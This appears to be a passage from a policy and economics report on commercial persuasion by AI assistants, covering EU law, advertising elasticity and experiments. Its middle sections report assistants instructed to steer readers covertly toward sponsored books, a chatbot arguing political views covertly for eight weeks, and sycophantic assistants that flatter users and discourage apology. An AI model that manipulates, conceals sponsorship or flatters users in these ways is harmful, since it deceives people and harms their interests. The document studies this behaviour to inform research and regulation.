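Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

But the ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Overpaying $2 for a charger is hardly significant harm, so the ban would probably miss most of the steering in this report's examples. The threshold also makes the size of the user's loss matter again, which strict supporters of fixed limits would want to avoid.

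Ordinary consumer law is stricter about small losses. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions, and a later amendment bans providing search results without disclosing payment for a higher ranking. A secretly sponsored recommendation might well break these rules.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would carry over the directive's bans and add new ones on deceptive and addictive design. The day after the proposal was published, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions. If they adopt it, companies would have to comply 12 months after it enters into force.

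Article 10 would forbid any business to design or run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An annex lists practices that would always be unfair, and the Commission could add to it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) counts ten of them, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. False claims that a product is almost sold out would also be illegal, according to *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A regulator wouldn't have to show that a listed practice cost anybody money, so the list is close to a pure fixed limit.

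It is less clear how Article 10 would apply to an assistant's words. Most familiar examples of deceptive design involve buttons, timers and menus, but an assistant could praise a sponsored charger too warmly without any deceptive element in its interface. A court might decide that the answers are part of how the company operates its interface, or it might rely instead on the older ban on misleading omissions.

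The proposal is less strict about engagement. It would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a company could break the law by manipulating people into staying even if they bought nothing (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain interactions with AI, but it mostly requires companies to give users a way to turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

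Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the off switch leaves users to protect themselves, much as cookie banners do. Among people who told the Commission they wanted action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, though these respondents were not a random sample of users. Still, the Commission clearly weighed advantages and disadvantages when it chose the off switch. It did something similar for the package as a whole, which it estimates would prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including lost time. So a legislature can reach a fixed limit by calculation, and someone who rejects side constraints can still support the ban in Article 10.

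The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues list these among the parts that need more study to determine whether they protect consumers well. Article 29 would ban circumvention in general, covering any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules.

A separate enforcement reform proposed alongside the act could let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in certain cross-border cases (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). For a company with $50 billion of revenue, OpenAI's approximate annual rate, the maximum would be $3 billion. If such a company cared only about money and earned $300 million from illegal persuasion, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it expected more than a one in ten chance of having to pay.

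A US bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, focuses on young people who use AI rather than on consumers in general.

### How forcefully to recommend

The main difficulty for a view built on prohibitions is that all advice influences people. An assistant that lists chargers has to put one first. It has to choose a tone and which facts to mention, and it can't avoid influence by saying nothing, because silence leaves users with whatever they were about to do. A designer who has banned deception still has to decide how hard the assistant should push an honest recommendation.

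A defender of fixed limits can accept this, because the limits settle which kinds of influence are allowed and leave the amount open. The designer can then choose the amount based on what helps the user, without considering the operator's margin.

The earlier user would gain $4 by switching to a better charger. If they value their time at $6 an hour, a half-minute explanation costs them 5 cents, so it is worth giving if it raises the chance that they switch by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the charger they were about to buy were a fire hazard, the assistant should be far more insistent. This rule still sets an optimum, with a marginal condition much like Dorfman and Steiner's, but the operator's profit doesn't appear in it. False urgency remains forbidden even if it would change the user's mind more quickly than the explanation.

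The other hybrid keeps profit as the goal and adds the limits as constraints. When persuasion costs almost nothing, the operator will use nearly everything the rules allow, as with the 4.6 truthful moves in the table. The exact wording of the limits therefore matters a great deal. If they forbid only false statements, the assistant can describe the sponsored charger truthfully and never mention the cheaper one. Limits on omissions must specify which ones are forbidden, because every answer leaves something out.

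One possible test is whether the assistant would have given the same answer if nobody had paid for the sale. The assistant could then leave something out for brevity but not for a commission. OpenAI promises roughly this in its principle of answer independence. Under this test, the profit optimum would not affect the answer itself. The operator could still choose how many labelled advertisements to show beside it, perhaps under a cap of the kind discussed in the last section.

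Profit-seeking also makes a ban harder to enforce. Suppose the operator in the table drafts its sales messages automatically, and a filter blocks 95% of the deceptive ones before users see them. At 0.2 cents a draft, the operator can write more to make up for those blocked. Each deceptive message that gets through now costs it 4 cents on average, and deception still persuades 16% of users, down from 19.8%. But if the operator also paid a penalty of one cent for every blocked draft, each successful lie would cost 23 cents. Even the first would bring in only 20 cents, so the operator would stop deceiving people. Someone who bans a practice outright still has to decide how large a penalty the ban needs, and that depends on the operator's margin.

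## How strongly users respond, and whether the response can be measured

An operator knows its margin, but its profit from persuasion also depends on how strongly users respond, which it may not know. Every version of the rule therefore needs a measure of that response, the advertising elasticity ε_A. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of ε_A for an AI assistant. Economists have estimated it for ordinary advertising for decades, and some of their best-known averages still differ by a factor of about five.

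### Ordinary advertising

Wright's average of 0.11 came from published studies, and other reviews of such studies put the long-run figure above 0.15. These averages are probably too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Experiments from the 1980s largely avoided this problem by randomly varying television advertising across households, and Leonard Lodish and colleagues found an average of only 0.05 for established products.

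*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) applies a single method to 288 brands of packaged goods. It relates the logarithm of each store's weekly sales to the logarithm of local advertising, counting advertisements from the past year but giving older ones less weight. The slope of that relationship is the elasticity. The main difficulty is that firms don't advertise at random. An ice cream maker, for example, advertises in summer, when sales would rise anyway. The paper therefore controls for differences between stores, seasons and national trends, and relies on variation in advertising caused by accidents in the market for television time, such as which local slots were available in a given week.

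Shapiro and colleagues found an average elasticity of 0.023 and a median of 0.014, and two thirds of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a charger maker whose margin is half its price, an elasticity of 0.11 justifies spending 5.5% of revenue on advertising, while 0.023 justifies only 1.2%. They estimate that more than 80% of the brands were losing money on their last dollar of advertising. Managers may overspend because they believe the inflated published figures, or because they fear for their careers if their advertising turns out to be unprofitable. So we shouldn't assume that a company finds its most profitable level of persuasion just because it wants to.

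Even with a randomised experiment, a firm may not learn much about its returns to advertising. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person and needed to raise purchases by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Purchases averaged $7, but their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary, was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. An experiment on two million people would probably detect the 35-cent increase, but one on 200,000 would miss it about three times in four.

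*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) found that the typical 95% confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. The overall return also doesn't tell the firm where to stop, since a campaign can be profitable while its last dollars lose money. To find the best budget, the firm has to compare several levels of spending, and the differences between their effects are smaller than the difference between advertising and not advertising.

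### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Persuasion by an assistant can have a much larger effect, which makes it easier to detect. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick one book from 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between about $3 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

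One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to an assistant that ran on one of three American models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2). In the chat placement group, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the active persuasion group, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them. A third chat group had the same persuasive assistant but saw a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels throughout. In the last group, the assistant tried to persuade people without letting them notice.

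| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Identified sponsored books | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
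| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

(These figures weight the five models equally, so active persuasion comes out at 61.2% instead of the raw 61.1% given earlier.)

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference by itself. Telling the assistant to persuade raised the share by another 34 points. The warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

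The fourth column gives the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Few people noticed any bias, even under active persuasion, but 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. So participants mostly failed to catch the assistant because they never became suspicious.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between any two groups, so people the assistant had tried to persuade were about as attached to their choices as everyone else. Keeping a book may not show that it was a good choice, however. The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who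 had kept it.

The researchers also examined which sales techniques were associated with success. The strongest predictors were caveats about unsponsored books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The assistants almost always praised sponsored books, so the researchers couldn't measure how much praise helped. The assistants chose their own techniques, so the associations may not be causal.

### Why these percentages are not elasticities

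The book experiment switched persuasion on or off, and going from none to some is an infinite percentage increase in effort. Economists sometimes get around this by measuring each change against the midpoint of its two values. The rise in sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2% is then a 78% increase, and any increase in effort from zero is a 200% increase, so the elasticity is 0.39. But the same rise in sponsored choices would give 0.39 whether the assistant had added one sentence or fifty.

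Under active persuasion, the assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Under concealed persuasion, it wrote 29 more. If we treat this gap as a rough measure of effort, the elasticity between the two levels is about 0.5. But the concealed version also criticised other books less and appealed less often to the reader's tastes, so this figure doesn't reflect the amount of text alone. An assistant can also widen the gap by writing less about rival books, which lowers its computing cost, so the gap is a poor guide to κ.

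Everyone in the experiment also had to pick a book, so the experiment could measure whether the assistant changed which book people chose, but not whether it could persuade people to choose a book when they otherwise wouldn't have. That is enough if *Q* counts a sponsor's sales. But an operator that earns the same commission on every book gains nothing from redirecting people, so it needs to know whether persuasion sells more books in total. The closest evidence is the share of people who kept their book, which didn't clearly increase.

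The stakes were low, too. The average book cost $7.40, yet most people gave theirs up for $1, and in a pilot nearly everyone gave it up for $2. People might be harder to persuade if they were spending their own money on something they cared about. On the other hand, a real advertiser would try to match books to readers instead of sponsoring them at random, which could make persuasion more effective. (The researchers were eventually unable to supply the eBooks and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

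### An experiment that would yield an elasticity

To estimate ε_A, an operator could randomly assign users to zero, one, two, four or eight promotional moves per shopping conversation, varying the number of moves but not the mix. It would also record how many moves the assistant actually made, since models don't follow instructions perfectly, and what they cost to generate. Users would spend their own money at normal prices and would be free to buy nothing. The operator would count the sponsor's sales separately from total sales, then track returns, cancellations and later use for several months to estimate L(A), the revenue lost through reduced trust.

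The number of users needed to measure the response depends on where on the curve the operator measures it. The table uses the earlier response curve, in which 20% of users buy the sponsored charger unprompted and persuasion can win over at most another 40%. It shows how many users each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Moves compared | Users who buy | Elasticity | Users needed per group |
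|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 45.3% and 54.6% | 0.27 | 450 |
| 4 and 8 | 59.3% and 60.0% | 0.02 | 73,000 |
| 5.3 and 5.8 | 59.8% and 59.9% | 0.01 | 5.6 million |

The last row starts from the level that is most profitable when a move costs 0.2 cents. University researchers could therefore measure the effect of the first few moves quite cheaply, but not the elasticity near the profit optimum. An operator with a billion users could measure that elasticity, and a regulator who wanted to check the operator's calculation would then have to rely on the operator's own data.

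### Persuasion about politics and charity

The closest thing to a test of different amounts of effort is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI model or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who earned bonuses for being persuasive. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement.

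In a follow-up, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took 92 seconds instead of less than one. Its effect on opinions fell from about 14 points to just under 10. So more than five times as many words produced only about 44% more persuasion, or roughly 0.2% more for each 1% increase in words. This resembles an elasticity, but the AI's speed changed along with its length, and the study measured changes in opinion rather than sales. A sales elasticity would usually be lower, because total sales include people who would have bought anyway.

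The same experiments suggest that checkable factual claims are a better unit of effort than words. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinions. An operator could count claims fairly easily. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart, so a count of claims would still not distinguish deception from information.

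Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. So AI persuasion affects what people do with money as well as what they say they believe, though the sum was small and came from the researchers.

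These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The fading may not matter to an operator on commission, which is paid when the user buys. An operator that wants a user to keep subscribing would need a more lasting effect or would have to keep persuading the user.

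All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

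Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. A broader three-question measure showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the covert chatbot had few openings. It raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions. The other reason is that a passing mention isn't very persuasive. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats ranked in the top third for openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

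*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. A sponsored recommendation is sure to reach someone who has asked an assistant for a phone charger. The book experiment is therefore closer to the open political conversation than to the covert one. If the assistant instead brings up chargers while helping with a history essay, the result from the covert conversation is probably the better guide.

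So users may respond strongly in shopping conversations and very weakly elsewhere. An ε_A averaged over all conversations would be low, and a regulator who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that sponsored recommendations hardly matter.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion. That seems plausible for unsolicited political persuasion, but the argument is weaker for shopping, where the user starts the conversation, wants a recommendation and can buy within seconds.

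The covert experiment also provides evidence about lost trust. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by about 0.11). Their actual use didn't measurably fall, but the researchers were paying them to use it. In the book experiment, few people noticed concealed persuasion during one short session. A user has many more chances to notice a pattern over eight weeks, so a single session probably understates L′(A).

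### Whether the response would stay the same

Even a good estimate of ε_A could go out of date as users learn what assistants do. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the AI's effect on political opinions by 48% but didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

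The warning and labels in the book experiment seem much weaker by comparison. They removed about 17% of the effect that active persuasion had beyond that of chat placement, but the margin of error included a reduction of about 44%, so the two results may be closer than they look. People may also have less reason to resist persuasion when they don't much mind which book they get.

If a warning did halve the effect on charger buyers, persuasion could win over at most another 20% of users instead of 40%. At 0.2 cents a move, the operator would reduce its effort only from 5.3 moves to 4.6, and the share of users who buy would fall from 59.8% to 39.8%. The warning would therefore protect a fifth of users, but the elasticity at the operator's chosen level of effort would rise from about 0.018 to 0.023. Anyone who tracked only the elasticity would wrongly conclude that users had become easier to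 persuade.

Rivals can also change the response. In the book experiment, sponsored books gained at the expense of unsponsored ones that the assistant described flatly or criticised. If every publisher paid for the same treatment, the assistant couldn't favour every book over the others, and much of the gain would disappear. A test with one sponsor would therefore overstate how much each sponsor gains once the others also pay.

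The response may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2. The book experiment found no significant differences between its five models, but each model had only about 80 users in each chat group, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

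An operator could repeat the test of one move against two whenever it released a new model, since the test takes only a few hundred users per group. It couldn't measure lost trust as quickly, because users may take months to notice that an assistant is steering them. By then the operator may have replaced the model that did it.

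## Whether choices and continued use show that users benefit

An operator could know exactly how many chargers each promotional move sells and still not know whether the buyers were better off. People who trust profit and exit to protect users would say that the buyers chose the charger and kept using the assistant, so both must have been worth having. People who want to correct the rule can't assume this, because if every choice were good for the person who made it, the user loss, *h*, would never be above zero and the rule would need no correction.

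### Revealed preference

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, someone who buys a white charger when a black one costs the same must like the white one at least as much, and someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes must prefer that to whatever else they could have done. This is a sensible default because users know things about their own needs that no regulator does, and they have to give something up to make a choice, which they don't when they state an opinion in a survey.

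We can infer benefit from people's choices only if they understand their options and want the same things when they choose as when they live with the result. Steering adds another difficulty, because the same user might pick one charger after talking to a neutral assistant and a different one after talking to a persuasive assistant. Both choices are voluntary, so revealed preference alone gives no reason to trust one over the other.

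### Products that look better than they are

Some products take a long time to show their faults. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, call these products "glossy" and ask what happens when a platform can tell which ones they are. (This model is separate from the one behind the advertising tax.)

In the model, a platform recommends one product at a time and sets its price. Users eventually get bad news about a bad product, though not while it is glossy, and never get any about a good one. The longer users go without bad news, the more confident they become that the product is good, and the more the platform can charge them.

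Suppose a budgeting app is worth $10 a month to a user if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the user thinks the two are equally likely. The user will pay up to $5 a month. Half of all bad apps start with their problem hidden, perhaps a fee the user can't see, and it stays hidden for ten months on average. When the problem isn't hidden, the user runs into it after a month on average. A user who has had no trouble after three months will think there is about a 70% chance that the app is good, and will pay up to $7 a month.

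That reasoning is correct as long as the platform knows no more than the user. But the platform may have learned from similar users which apps are glossy. Every glossy app in the model is bad, so the platform could use this knowledge to protect the user, but whether it does depends on how long the gloss lasts.

If the gloss lasts three days on average, only 6% of users will still be paying for a glossy app after three months, compared with 68% for an app that the platform knows isn't glossy. The platform earns more by avoiding the glossy app, so users benefit from what it knows. If the gloss lasts ten months on average, 82% will still be paying for the glossy app after three months, and the other app overtakes it only after about five months. A platform that cares mainly about the near future will then recommend the glossy app even though it is bad, and a patient platform would do the same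 if the gloss lasted for years.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that users gain from the platform's knowledge if gloss fades quickly enough and lose if it fades slowly enough. When gloss lasts, a larger range of products can make users worse off, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one that appeals to them. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), keeps these conclusions.

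Users buy the glossy app voluntarily, renew every month and become more confident in it until they get bad news about it. The app is worthless, but its price rises from $5 a month to $7 after three months and more than $8 after ten. This result depends on users not realising what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any surprising recommendation as a warning, and the platform might gain nothing from its knowledge. An assistant's operator could be in a similar position to the platform, since people may tell an assistant how much they like a new purchase and then ask it for help when the purchase breaks.

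### Using a service more and gaining less

People can also understand a service and still use it more than they want to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who refills the empty bowl may have misread what the guest wants.

In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open the service, and its preferences count as the user's welfare. The impulsive side can keep the user there afterwards. For an assistant, say each exchange of messages is worth *v* to the reflective side and takes time worth *W*. After each exchange, there is a chance *q* that the user still has something to gain from another. Once they have nothing more to gain, there is a chance *p* each time that impulse carries them into another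 exchange anyway. A user who opens the assistant can then expect:

Exchanges = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The impulsive exchanges add to engagement, but they only cost the user time. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose an exchange takes a minute, the user values their time at $6 an hour, and a useful exchange is worth 15 cents. Then *W* is 10 cents. If *q* is 0.8, the user has five useful exchanges on average. The operator earns 0.6 cents a minute, as in the earlier example.

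| Chance that impulse prolongs the session (*p*) | Minutes per session | User's net benefit | Operator's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 0.50 | 6 | 15 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 0.67 | 7 | 5 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 cents |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Going from five minutes to seven earns the operator 1.2 cents and costs the user 20 cents. Engagement keeps rising until the user's benefit has disappeared, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only *p*, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. Being able to quit protects users in this model, but only from ending up worse off than if the assistant didn't exist. The operator can still take away nearly everything they gain.

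The operator also can't tell what is happening from the length of the session. If the assistant became more useful, so that *q* rose to about 0.86 while *p* stayed at zero, sessions would also last seven minutes, and users would gain 35 cents from each. The platform in the paper aims to help users, but it can see only how long they stay.

Engagement and welfare can also rise together up to a point. A warmer tone, for example, might make a conversation both more enjoyable and harder to end. Suppose a useful exchange is worth 15 cents plus 8 cents times *p*. The user's benefit then grows from 25 cents to 35 cents as *p* rises to 0.5. A designer who avoided everything tempting would miss this gain. As *p* rises further, the benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 11 minutes.

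### An experiment on phone use

The best evidence that people use digital services more than they want to comes from research on phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

They paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. So using the apps today increases how much people want to use them later.

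The researchers also gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with changes taking effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of revealed preference, because the same person chose on Monday to spend less time on Instagram on Tuesday and would have chosen on Tuesday to spend more.

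Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. In a 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, they report that this effect varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The brief also estimates the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Spread over 48 excess minutes a day, this is only about half a cent per minute, far less than the 10 cents that a completely wasted minute cost in the example above, so the excess minutes must have been nearly worth the time. If the loss per minute rises steadily from zero on the first excess minute, the last one costs about 0.9 cents. That is still more than the 0.6 cents the operator earns, so under the corrected rule the operator would not prolong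 the session, though the margin is small.

These estimates come from volunteers who used social media early in the pandemic. An assistant may be less tempting than Instagram because people often open it to finish a task, or more tempting because it can respond to each person individually.

### Assistants that flatter or befriend

Research on assistants has mostly studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their actions or didn't. People whose assistant endorsed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more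 willing to use it again.

These are intentions that users reported right after one conversation, and some users may have been in the right. When a user doesn't apologize, much of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, so it wouldn't appear in *h*, which counts only the user's loss.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better understood by it than users of the neutral one did, and this feeling grew. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).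 They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% said they most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

People can want to use an assistant more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to make it friendlier or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet they felt sadder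 about parting from the friendlier versions, and this difference widened over the month. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. An operator that measured success by return visits would probably have considered the friendlier versions a success.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found much better results for users and much stronger support for revealed preference. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax someone owes. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary or an extra-sycophantic chatbot.

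The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change the gap. Users also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so in this case they preferred the chatbot that helped them more.

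The results partly conflict because the studies compare different things. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral assistant, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as the average commercial model. People may like the amount of flattery they now get without wanting more. Consistent with this, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users were less satisfied with a deliberately objective assistant than with the default one, but didn't rate the default differently from two more sycophantic versions. The subject probably matters too, since users have less reason to feel defensive about a tax question than about a quarrel with a friend.

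Users may also have learned to discount flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how an assistant that selects evidence to fit a user's hypothesis can make the user certain of it with little support, if the user takes the evidence at face value. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moved frequent AI users further from their initial leanings than it moved other people, perhaps because frequent users knew what to expect from it. This is some evidence against the naivety that the glossy-product model assumes, though flattery is easier to notice than a hidden fee.

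An assistant can also do a lot of good with very little engagement. In the randomised trial *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup led to a lasting reduction in distress. A company that measured success by return visits would have undervalued that session.

Surveys are weaker evidence than these experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study linking intensive use of companion chatbots to lower well-being, especially among people with little offline support. People who are already anxious or lonely may talk to chatbots more, so we can't use these associations to estimate *h*.

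### The case for trusting users anyway

People may enjoy use that critics call excessive. About 42% of participants in the phone experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones. And a service can be worth having even if people overuse it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse of social media costs Americans about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. A regulator that considered only overuse could easily destroy more value than it saved.

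A habit doesn't prove that someone is making a mistake either. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that a person could form a habit rationally, knowing that using something today would make them want it more tomorrow. The phone experiment partly supports this idea, because participants correctly predicted that cutting back would have a lasting effect. But fully forward-looking people who knew three weeks in advance that they would be paid to use their phones less would have started cutting back early, to make the later reduction easier. Participants who had this notice cut back early by only about 12% as much as such people would have.

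More basically, somebody has to decide which preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues count only users' reflective preferences. But if a user plans to go to bed at ten and instead enjoys a conversation until midnight, staying up may not have been a mistake, because the plan may have been too strict. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden objects to the assumption that people who choose inconsistently have an underlying rational self with consistent preferences. If no such self exists, a planner who claims to act for it may just be imposing their own tastes. Similarly, people who become less satisfied with their friends after talking to a very attentive assistant may have been harmed, or may have learned to expect more from their friends.

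This objection is strongest against a regulator that decides how long people should talk to an assistant, and much weaker against a time limit that users set for themselves, as most people in the phone experiment did when given the chance.

### Ways to measure user loss

A researcher could tell users which options were sponsored and see whether they change their minds. In the book experiment, about one in seven of the people who had kept a book after the assistant's persuasion gave it up once they knew. This share isn't an amount of money, so to estimate *h*, the researcher could show buyers of the sponsored charger the one they would otherwise have bought and ask how much they would pay to swap. If the average answer is $2, then *h* is about $2.

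But some people will swap because they are annoyed that they were steered, and others will keep what they have out of inertia. Disclosing the sponsor also doesn't reveal the product's faults. Users who learn that the budgeting app's maker paid for the recommendation may still think it is a good app, because they haven't been charged its hidden fee yet.

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking how much they would have to pay someone to stop using it. This compares having the service with not having it, but *h* depends on what the user would have had without the steering. In the table above, the user whose sessions last seven minutes would want 5 cents to skip one, but 25 cents if the sessions didn't include the impulsive exchanges. The first payment alone makes the assistant seem beneficial and doesn't show that the user would be better off without those exchanges. To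 measure that difference, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant and compare the payments they ask for.

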